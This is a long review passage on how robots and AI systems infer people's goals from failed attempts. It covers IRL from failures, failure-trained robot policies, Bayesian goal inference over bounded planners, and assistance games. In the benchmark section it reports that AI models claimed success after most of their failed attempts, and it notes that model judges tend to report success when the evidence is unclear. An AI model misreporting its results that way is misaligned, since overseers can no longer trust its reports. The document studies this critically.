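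To test whether the human attempts helped, they started the search from either five human attempts or five random points. The two did about equally well when the algorithm searched only for the delay, but the human attempts were clearly better when it searched for both delay and speed. It makes sense that human guidance becomes more valuable as the search space grows. However, the five human attempts could include successes. In this part of the study, a trial also counted as a success if its settings were close enough to the average of earlier human successes, and this criterion probably gave the human starting points an advantage.

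People reached their first success sooner than the algorithm, but the algorithm was better at repeating a success. It also coped with errors that built up in the robot's motors. Because of these errors, a speed and delay that worked at first stopped working after about four repetitions. When the algorithm adjusted the delay after every real trial, the robot hit the ball five to eight times out of ten.

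### Who tells the robot to stop

The robot with the foam block had no representation of an upright block. Its controller converted positions into velocities, and the robot produced one run after another until a human observer saw a success and stopped it, as Grollman and Billard describe. In the other task, the robot would have kept launching the ball at the old place if someone had moved the basket. Ackerman had to add a correction to *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, explaining that the robot could not yet infer the user's overall goal. The robot used the person's failures to decide where to search, but it relied on the observer to recognize when it had reached the goal.

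Robots can now get a guess about the goal from a separate AI model. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) gave GPT-5 frames from videos of people failing at tasks such as a backflip or a jump onto a box. The model described what each person was trying to do, proposed reward functions for it, and estimated when the attempt started to go wrong. A simulated humanoid robot learned to copy the person up to roughly that moment, then to finish the task by maximizing the reward. Its success rates on six tasks ranged from 41.7% to 100%. Without the person's movements to copy, it scored zero on all six, so the failed attempts supplied part of the method as well as evidence of the goal.

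The backflip had the lowest rate. Turning upside down counted for only 0.05 in the reward, and when the robot stopped copying early, it jumped backwards and landed on its feet without flipping. It still scored quite well on the reward. Idrees and Choi could tell that it had failed because they had written their own criteria for success rather than using the model's.

Researchers increasingly leave that judgment to a model too. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.50. On assembly tasks that depended on physical contact, no model scored above 0.60. Newer or more specialized models may well do better. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports 95.2% for a model judging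 a type of robot it was trained on, but it did worse with robots and laboratories it had not seen.

The judge's mistakes matter a great deal when a robot stops at the first reported success. Suppose that one trial in five succeeds, as in the ping-pong game, and that the judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. In every 100 trials it will report about 15 real successes and 18 false ones, so the robot will more likely than not stop on a failure. The odds could be worse, because the models in *FailBench* tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. If nobody could check the task's results, there would be no reliable way to notice the mistake, and a longer search would not help.

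## Failures used as examples of what to avoid

The donut method used failures to decide where a robot should search, but did not infer what the person wanted. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, tried to infer a reward function from both successful and failed runs, looking for one under which an agent would behave like the successes and unlike the failures. To their knowledge, theirs was the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from both.

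They used failures for practical reasons. A reward function for driving a car is hard to write down, but anyone can label a learner's drives as successes or failures. With a safe simulator, even a non-expert can demonstrate many ways to fail. Earlier IRL methods had filtered out failed runs as noise.

A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the whole run may have been wrong or only one detail. A successful run is worth imitating even if it isn't perfect.

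### Matching features

The algorithm extends maximum causal entropy IRL, which describes each situation with a set of features, such as whether the robot is next to a person. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Here φ₁ is the amount of the first feature when the agent takes action a in situation s, and w₁ is its weight. A designer chooses the features, and the algorithm has to find the weights.

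A feature expectation, μ, is a feature's total over a run, averaged over many runs. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. So if the designer has chosen the right features, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards.

Many policies can match the expert in this sense. The algorithm picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the most random policy that still matches. ("Causal" means that each choice can depend on what has already happened but not on what happens later.) This avoids reading preferences into the data that the data don't support. The resulting policy is

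π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the average V of the situation that follows. This is almost the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1, except that Q here is calculated for an agent that keeps choosing with the same randomness after the current step, rather than one that acts as well as possible from then on.

To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess, computes the policy, and compares the policy's feature expectations with those of the successful runs. It then adjusts each weight:

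new wₖ = old wₖ − α × [μₖ(policy) − μₖ(successes)]

The step size α is a small number. If the policy bumps into people more often than the expert does, the weight on bumping falls, and the next policy bumps into them less. The algorithm repeats this until the policy and the expert match.

### A second set of weights

Shiarlis and colleagues give every feature a second weight, u, which comes from the failed runs:

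uₖ = [μₖ(policy) − μₖ(failures)] / λ

The reward then weights feature k by wₖ + uₖ. The term uₖ is positive if the policy already has more of the feature than the failures do and negative if it has less, so it pushes the policy further from the failures in whichever direction it already differs.

The number λ controls how strong this effect is. The algorithm starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no influence at first, and then reduces λ at each step until λ reaches a minimum. Without this gradual change, the weights can oscillate.

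The policy must still match the successes. If it matches them exactly, the failures can influence only what the successes leave undetermined. For example, an expert who never goes near an obstacle reveals little about how bad it would be to hit one. In one simulation, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the new algorithm learned that the obstacle and its surroundings were bad.

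### A near miss with two features

Learning what to avoid from a failure can go wrong when the failure is a near miss. In an invented example, a robot is learning to carry a full cup along a counter to a shelf. One feature is the fraction of the distance that the cup travels, and the other is 1 if the cup spills and 0 if it doesn't. A person carries the cup 0.9 of the way and spills it. The robot's current policy gets the cup halfway on average and spills it half the time.

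With λ = 1, the second weight for spilling is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which sensibly discourages spills. But the second weight for distance is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which discourages the robot from approaching the shelf. If this were the only run available, the robot would begin stopping earlier. Once it was stopping at 0.2 of the way, the weight would be 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and the robot would keep even further from the shelf, even though the shelf was the person's goal and they nearly reached it.

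Shiarlis and colleagues anticipated this problem and reply that the algorithm discounts features that the failures share with the successes. If someone also shows the robot a successful run, in which the cup travels the whole way without spilling, the first set of weights leads the robot to the shelf. Once it gets there reliably without spills, the second set's weight for distance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and its weight for spilling is 0 − 1 = −1. The near miss now has little effect on how far the robot goes, but a strong effect on how carefully it holds the cup.

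This reply is good when successes are available. If nobody has completed the task, there are no successes to pull the robot back, and the direction in which the failures push it depends on its starting policy. A robot that got the cup 95% of the way would learn to go further, while one that got it halfway would learn to retreat. The reply also depends on the designer including a feature, such as spilling, that separates a near miss from a success.

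### Where the failures came from

The researchers first tested the algorithm in a simulation where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The test had three versions. They wrote one reward function for good behaviour and another for bad behaviour, computed a policy for each, and used these policies to generate the "successful" and "failed" runs.

| Scenario | Reward behind the successes | Reward behind the failures |
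|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle |
| Overlapping | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle and reach the target |
| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle |

In all three scenarios, the new algorithm's policies scored higher on the good reward than policies from ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. In the overlapping scenario, the robot still headed for the target even though the failed runs also went there, which supports the researchers' reply about shared features. The complementary scenario is the best case for using failures, because only the failures contained information about avoiding the obstacle. The robot scored even lower on the bad reward than the successful runs did.

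In the contrasting scenario, the advantage persisted when the successes began from 2,000 starting positions and the failures from five. This is a little surprising, since so many successes should leave little to learn from the failures. The comparison stopped after 60 rounds of learning, so some of the advantage may reflect faster learning.

Another simulation involved a factory where an agent had to shape, clean, paint and join two parts. Joining the parts had the largest weight, 0.4, in the reward behind the successes, but a weight of −2 in the reward behind the failures. The failures therefore came from an agent that was good at avoiding assembly, rather than one that tried to assemble the object and did it badly.

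The last test used data from a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person move around a room and talk to people in it. In 47 runs, an expert drove the robot towards someone while steering around another person in a socially appropriate way. The researchers also collected 59 bad runs, using a simulator for safety, by intentionally making the robot drive into people, follow them, or stop right next to them.

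Nobody knew the true reward functions behind this driving, so the researchers couldn't score the algorithm against them. Instead, they applied ordinary IRL to the good and bad runs separately, treated the two resulting reward functions as the truth, and generated new runs from them for the test. The new algorithm did substantially better than ordinary IRL on the good reward and about equally well on the bad one. This shows that it can recover a model fitted to human driving, but people didn't judge how politely the robot drove.

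In all of these experiments, the failures came from an agent or driver with a different aim. They are negative examples, labelled as behaviour to avoid regardless of whether the agent or driver was trying to reach the goal. The overlapping scenario comes closest to a real failed attempt because the agent did go to the target, but its reward also favoured hitting the obstacle. The experiments give decent evidence that negative examples help, especially when successes are scarce, but they don't test whether the algorithm can learn from people who tried to reach the goal and failed.

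### Grasps that were slightly off

*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang, 2019) used real failed attempts. People in virtual reality controlled a simulated robot's gripper and tried to pick up objects. They had 87 successes and 33 failures with cuboids, and 76 successes and 44 failures with mugs. A physics engine determined which grasps were stable. The failed attempts often differed from the successful ones only in the last few steps, when the fingers ended up slightly out of place.

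Xie and colleagues use a version of Bayesian IRL whose likelihood has two parts. One part treats every run, including the failures, as an attempt to earn reward. The other favours reward functions whose best policy resembles the successes and differs from the failures. A near miss is therefore used as evidence about the goal as well as an example of what to avoid, which seems better than using it only as an example of what to avoid. They report a significant improvement over existing methods, though they scored all the methods against a reward function they had built from the successful grasps.

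### Robots that already have instructions

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction gives the robot its goal, so designers can use failures purely to improve how the robot achieves that goal.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model built by the company Physical Intelligence learned from its own attempts. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake. The reward is −1 for every step before the last. The last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. A separate model learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

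The researchers use these predictions to judge individual actions. If an action improves the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold, they add the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input. Otherwise they add "Advantage: negative". They train the model on all the labeled actions, and set the label to positive when the robot is working. An action early in a failed attempt can still get a positive label if it made progress, which avoids much of the trouble with near misses because the researchers don't have to reject the whole run.

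The method more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers chose the collar criterion and conveyed it through the labels, so the robot did not infer it from anyone's behaviour.

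Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a later Physical Intelligence model with more detailed labels. They labeled good and bad runs with the robot's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. Without these labels, they explain, a model averages the different ways of doing a task and performs poorly. At run time they ask the model for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The model matched specialized versions that the company had trained for single tasks, such as making espresso, and did better than a version trained without the labels.

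Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, came closer to the idea of repelling a policy from failures. They trained one component to generate actions like those in successful runs and another to generate actions like those in failed runs. The robot follows the first component while moving away from the suggestions of the second. The strength of the repulsion is

α × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two components' predictions. When they agree, the repulsion is zero, and when they point in opposite directions, it is 2α. The reason is much like Shiarlis and colleagues' reply about shared features. Successful and failed runs often begin with the same reach towards an object, and a strong repulsion at that stage could suppress a perfectly good action.

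Too much repulsion reduced the benefit. In a simulated cube-stacking task, the success rate was 76.7% without repulsion, 84.7% with a repulsion strength of α = 1, and 76.0% with α = 5. In a longer task, α = 5 did better than no repulsion (66.0% compared with 56.0%) but worse than α = 1 (71.3%). On a real robot arm picking up a yellow cube, the method raised the success rate from 50% to 92%.

Failures can also show a robot what to practise. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuild the scene of each real failure in a simulator, train the robot's model there, and then run it in the real world again to find its next failures.

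### When failure data doesn't help

Adding failures to the training data can also make a robot worse. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks, each with a hidden trap. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action models on runs labeled as successes or failures, then asked for success at test time. One model, π0.5, solved two of 31 test cases within three attempts, down from seven when trained on successes alone. The other, DM0.5-MEM, solved one, down from six.

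The amount of training was fixed, so adding failures meant training on fewer successes. The researchers could not say how much of the decline this explained. Their labels may also have contributed, because they covered whole runs, whereas the labels for π∗0.6 distinguished between individual actions.

General-purpose AI models made better use of their own failures on the same benchmark. They controlled the robot through software tools and could reason about what had happened. GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. On tasks where the scene reset after a failure, it reached 86% when it could remember its earlier attempts and 62% when it could not.

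The benchmark distinguishes slips, such as a missed grasp, from traps, where the plan itself is wrong. One trap is a lock that opens only when the key turns anticlockwise. Repeating the same action may work after a slip, but a robot that always turns the key clockwise will keep failing. The models often treated traps as slips. In about half of the attempts where GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 missed the hidden cause, the model attributed the failure to its movements and adjusted things like speed or force. Revealing the cause raised Opus 5.5's recovery rate from 43% to 93%.

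The models knew the goal from their instructions but still struggled to explain why they had failed to reach it. They also had trouble recognizing when they had failed, and claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts on two tasks where failure was hard to see.

### Inferring what a language model learned

Language model research uses the same vocabulary, although "failure" means something different there. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. Unlike the robot systems above that start with instructions, their method infers the goal that training had given the model.

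For each prompt, the algorithm pairs an answer from the original model with one from the detoxified model and looks for a reward function that scores the detoxified model's answer higher. A failure here is a pair whose answers the inferred reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The algorithm gives these pairs extra weight and applies a stricter training objective to them. The failures are therefore the observer's mistakes, and the language model's own behaviour in those pairs may be perfectly good.

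When Patel and colleagues trained a model with the reward their method inferred, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% using standard IRL and 4% using the true reward. Evidence that their inferred reward was closer to the true one is mixed. On a measure of distance from the true reward, the two versions of standard IRL scored 0.69 and 0.71. The new method scored 0.67 and 0.63 when it used true toxicity labels to identify failures, but 0.85 and 0.82 when it identified them from the inferred scores alone. They describe the version without labels as the most faithful, which contradicts these figures. That version did produce the best classifier of toxic and non-toxic answers, so a reward function can get better at ranking the available examples while moving further from the true reward.

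## Inferring the goal of a planner that reaches a dead end

Some failures can't be fixed by trying again. If someone uses her only key on the wrong door, what she wanted may be out of reach for good, but people watching can often still tell what it was. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm designed to do the same, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It has to infer the goal from behaviour and an explicit model of how people plan badly, without instructions or labels showing which runs failed.

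Their main example is a maze with locked doors, keys, and a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Each key opens one door and is then used up. The observer knows the layout, the rules, and that the agent wants one of the gems, but not which one. In one run the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze, and spends its key on the first door guarding the blue gem. It needed the two keys it ignored, and it can no longer reach any gem.

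SIPS did not clearly favour any of the three gems when the agent picked up the key. It dropped red when the agent passed the red gem's door, and began to favour blue when the agent turned towards the first blue door, two steps before using the key. It still favoured blue after the failure.

### Why the other methods missed it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a version of Bayesian IRL that models the agent as Boltzmann-rational. That model treats wasting the key as a random slip, like a step in the wrong direction. It can't account for a hasty planner being quite likely to head straight for the nearest blue door when it wants the blue gem. Once the key is gone, every action has zero value under every goal, so all actions become equally likely and the goal probabilities stop changing. In the example, the red gem was the most probable goal at that point. The model discounts distant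 rewards, which had favoured gems that took less time to reach.

A second method, plan recognition as planning, scores each goal by how far the agent has strayed from the shortest route:

P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra steps)

The method counts extra steps by adding the steps taken so far to the length of the shortest route from there to the goal, then subtracting the length of the shortest route from the start. At β = 1, a detour of three steps makes a goal about 20 times less probable. But the calculation assumes that a route to the goal still exists. When the agent wasted its key, the method reset each gem's probability to one third, even though it had already ruled out red. In another failed run, the yellow gem was still obtainable, and the method inferred that yellow was the agent's goal.

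### A planner that looks only a few steps ahead

SIPS assumes that the agent plans for a while, acts on what it has found, and then plans again. At each planning stage, the model first draws a search budget at random, which is the number of situations the agent will consider before it stops thinking. In most of the experiments the average was 38. The agent then searches forward from where it is, and is more likely to explore situations that look promising:

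P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ), where f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to situation s, h(s) is a rough estimate of the distance from s to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. In the maze, h(s) is a distance that ignores doors, so a square just outside a locked door looks promising if the gem is on the other side.

When the budget runs out, the agent has a partial plan that leads to the last situation it explored. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, then searches again with a new budget. An agent with a large budget would usually discover that it needs the other two keys. One with a small budget may stop searching at the first blue door, go there, and open it.

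The planning model puts the randomness in the planning rather than in the individual steps, which changes what we can infer from the steps. If an agent turns round and walks ten squares back, it has probably made a new plan under this model, whereas under the Boltzmann model it might have made ten separate mistakes.

To see how this rescues the blue gem, suppose that a short-sighted seeker of the blue gem would waste the key with probability 0.3, and a seeker of the red gem would do so with probability 0.05. With equal priors, and leaving yellow aside, the probability of blue is

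0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86

An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out blue. If the observer thought the agent was careful but not perfect, and used 0.01 instead of 0.3, the probability of blue would be 0.17. So the same wasted key can make either gem the more likely goal, depending on how short-sighted the observer thinks the agent is.

### Keeping the guesses that fit

Nobody can list every plan that an agent might have had in mind, so SIPS works with a sample of them. Each member of the sample, called a particle, is a complete guess about the agent: a goal, the partial plan it is following, and the path it should therefore take. The algorithm

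1. draws goals from the prior and creates a set of particles,
2. moves each particle forward one step, extending its plan only if the plan has run out,
3. compares the position it predicts with the one observed, and cuts the particle's weight if they differ,
4. adds up the weights for each goal to get that goal's probability.

With the researchers' settings, a particle that puts the agent one square away from its real position has its weight cut by a factor of about 3,000. If the sample began with 100 particles for blue and 100 for red, and 30 of the blue particles and five of the red ones predicted the wasted key, those 35 would hold nearly all the remaining weight. Blue's share would be 30/35, or 0.86 again.

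Such a sample can run out of good guesses. When too few particles carry most of the weight, SIPS copies the better ones and drops the rest. It can also propose a different goal for a particle, or replan from around the point where the particle's path left the observed one. SIPS needed these extra moves for the failed runs in the maze, but the researchers found them hard to tune, and they slowed the algorithm.

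### How well it works

Eight people (the paper's supplement says five) watched ten runs in the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and rated how likely each gem was to be the goal at every sixth step. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average ratings. Bayesian IRL's correlated at only 0.51, even though the researchers had used the recorded runs to choose which situations it calculated values for. This is a small pilot study, but the gap is large.

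SIPS looks less impressive on accuracy. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through each imperfect run.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, runs seen in advance | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
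| Stacking lettered blocks into a word | 5 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Plan recognition did best on every task, even though the researchers generated these runs with SIPS's own model of the agent. It was slower, taking about 330 seconds per step on the server task compared with 27 for SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that most of these tasks have no dead ends, so the table mostly doesn't test the ability that SIPS was designed for. The evidence for that ability is a few worked examples and the comparison with people.

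The researchers then tested SIPS on agents that didn't match its assumptions. In the maze, it ranked the right gem first in 73% of runs when its assumptions were correct. This fell to 53% for agents with much smaller search budgets and 58% for Boltzmann-rational agents. It was 79% for runs by five people, but the supplement describes recording each person's actions once they had reached the goal, so these runs may have included few dead ends.

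SIPS needs a lot of information beforehand. The researchers gave it three to 20 possible goals, the exact rules of each task, and a rough idea of what the agent would find promising. They also assumed that the agent knew the rules, but someone with a mistaken belief about what the controls do could plan perfectly and still fail.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Bad planning is only one reason why people fail. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to cover mistakes in goals, plans and actions. The agent may temporarily have the wrong goal in mind, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" in lettered blocks sets out to spell "paer". It may have the right goal but a short-sighted plan. Or it may have a good plan but carry it out badly, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place. At each step, the model assigns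 a small probability to the goal being scrambled and another to the agent taking an unintended action.

In the misspelling example, people realized the word was "pear" as soon as the agent had stacked all four letters, despite the wrong order. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because moving the blocks of "paer" one at a time onto a new tower reverses them and spells "reap" in four moves, whereas "pear" takes six. A model that infers the goal only from which one is nearest will therefore choose a word the agent was probably not trying to spell.

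The researchers compared the models with the judgements of 18 people in the maze and 27 people in the block task, using 16 runs for each. Overall, the full model correlated best with average human judgements in both tasks, at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the block task. For some kinds of mistake, simpler models did as well or slightly better. The Boltzmann model handled bad plans in the block task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which look much like slips. It did much worse in the maze, where a bad plan could stop the agent from getting the gem. The extra levels therefore seem to matter most when a mistake lasts for a while or can't be undone.

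People could infer the goal without diagnosing the mistake. When the researchers asked about the last two runs, participants noticed a mistake in 81% of the maze runs that had one and 70% of the block runs, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

### Helping before the mistake

If an observer works out that someone wanted the blue gem only after she has wasted the key, it is too late to help her get it. A helper has to act earlier, when several goals are still possible. *MindZero* (2026) describes this dilemma in a task where a helper watches someone assemble two coloured blocks. If the helper waits too long, there is little left to do, and if it acts too early, it may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) looks for cues such as someone repeatedly failing at an action, and steps in only when a false belief or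 an unstated goal is blocking the person's progress.

Researchers often describe the problem as an assistance game. It has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the human knows the goal. Together they try to maximize

J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) ]

where s is the situation at time t, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ is the goal, which the assistant can't see. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over everything uncertain. Unlike an ordinary IRL algorithm, the assistant learns and helps at the same time, so it can ask a question, or do part of the job and see whether the person undoes it.

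An assistant that is unsure of a person's goal can choose the action that minimizes the expected number of steps the person will still need. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) added such an assistant to the keys-and-gems maze. In an invented example, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to blue being the goal and 0.4 to red, and compares how many steps the person would still need after each action it could take.

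| Assistant's action | Steps left if blue | Steps left if red | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key for the blue gem's door | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Fetch a key for the red gem's door | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Open a door that lies on both routes | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The third action is the best choice for an assistant that doesn't know which gem the person wants, even though it isn't the best action for either gem. An assistant that acted on its most probable guess would fetch the blue key. A weakness of the rule is that it calculates later costs as if the assistant will know the goal after this step, so it assigns no value to doing something only to find out more.

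If the assistant treats its own behaviour as part of a joint plan, it may infer from having stood still that the person wants something that requires no help. The researchers avoided this by updating the probabilities only on what the person did and said.

### Building a house without seeing the plans

Researchers long studied assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a transparent blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1 point.

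PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training and this discouraged it from building. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. If the assistant thinks a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so on the immediate reward alone it is worth placing once p is above one half. The assistant can therefore start on the parts it is sure about, such as digging out the foundations after watching the person mark their outline, without knowing anything about the roof.

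Training required a model of how people build, including their inefficiencies. Models that only pursued the reward predicted people's actions poorly and finished houses much faster than people could. A model that only imitated people was too slow, because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues combined the two approaches, so their model of human error came partly from recordings of five people building, rather than from a formula alone. The combined model completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people.

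With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7, and an expert human's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

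This is strong evidence that an assistant can be useful long before it is certain of the goal. But the participants knew exactly what they wanted to build, could see when it was finished, and could have built it alone. During training, the assistant was also rewarded by a program that had the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, and another that knows the task would judge the result. This would reward an assistant for doing the task rather than appearing to do it, provided the judge can tell the difference.

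### Assistants that are too sure of themselves

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a simple case in which a person can't get what they want from an assistant that uses ordinary IRL. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to make one of two shapes, A or B. At a certain point, the only good move for A is to put a block at the side, while B still needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and puts a block at the side.

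A perfect builder would do this with probability 1 if she wanted A and ½ if she wanted B. If the robot's prior for A was b, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2 the result is 0.33, so the robot still treats B as the more likely goal and finishes it by adding a block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot finishes B by adding one at the side. Whenever b is below one third, she can't get shape A whatever she does. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, since the calculation already treats her as perfectly rational.

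Their solution is to treat her move as a deliberate signal. A block on top would clearly show that she wanted B, so the robot reads a block at the side as a request for A. They prove that this resolves the uncertainty in one step for a certain class of games. It also makes the robot more responsive to people in general, which they consider valuable even if people don't signal on purpose. Relying on this would be riskier with failed attempts, because a person who puts a block in the wrong place by accident sends a clear signal that she didn't intend.

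Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds and both adapt. The number of joint strategies grows very quickly, reaching 10²⁰ with only ten possible goals and ten actions each. They give the first efficient algorithms that guarantee the pair will earn, over many rounds, close to 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The assistant in their model sees the reward after every round, so the guarantee doesn't cover tasks whose results nobody can score.

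### When the true goal is not on the list

The probabilities an observer assigns to the goals on its list add up to one, even if all of those goals explain the behaviour badly. Suppose an agent wants a green gem that the observer doesn't know about, and its behaviour would have a probability of 0.001 if it wanted the blue gem and 0.0001 if it wanted the red one. With equal priors, the observer will be 91% sure that the agent wants the blue gem, though neither goal explains the behaviour well.

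*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can happen when people correct a robot by pushing it. If someone pushes the robot because she wants it to stay further away from her, and it can't represent her comfort, it will change its objective in a way she didn't intend. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to demonstrations. The robot estimates β, the reliability of the person's behaviour, along with the goal. If the person's behaviour looks close to random under every goal on the list, the robot can conclude that the list is probably missing something. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the correction.

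They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot usually identified that goal with high confidence. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a goal the robot could not represent, its confidence was low for every goal, as the researchers had hoped. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that avoiding the laptop was the goal.

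Failed attempts make this check harder to use. A clumsy attempt at a goal on the list also looks close to random, so a robot that ignores whatever it can't explain will ignore many failures. A better error model, like the one in SIPS, can explain more of them. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a richer set of possible goals will more often find one that seems to fit. A richer set of possible mistakes probably has the same effect.

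Another approach adds to the list of possible goals as the agent acts. The method in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes goals that fit the subgoals an agent has already achieved, then discards those that would make its actions irrational. In the block-stacking task, it was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. It also reproduced some of the wrong guesses that people make when the first few letters are misleading. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that share control with a person, and keeps several forms of assistance under consideration rather than committing to one.

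In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose goals during a conversation, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. They tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, with answers in place of goals. When the candidates always included the correct answer, their best method chose it every time. When a model had to propose the candidates itself, the same method was right 33% of the time, and the alternatives did about as badly. They used small models, and stronger ones would probably propose better candidates. In a conversation, the user can also supply what the list is missing, as when a shopper who has asked for cake ingredients later adds that the cake must contain no dairy.

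## Pilots who crash because they misjudge the controls

SIPS assumes that the agent knows the rules. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), studied people who get the rules wrong. They used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners often crash, and the researchers propose that they are acting sensibly for the physics they believe in, which differs from the game's. If so, an observer who knows what a player believes can work out where the player is trying to go.

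### Why a drift to the left is ambiguous

Suppose a lander drifts steadily to the left because the pilot keeps pressing the button that pushes it that way. She may want to land on the left. She may also want to land on the right and have the two side thrusters mixed up. The observer has to consider her goal and her belief together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the calculation for beliefs that can change from step to step. If the belief stays the same, it simplifies to

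P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × Π P(action | belief, goal)

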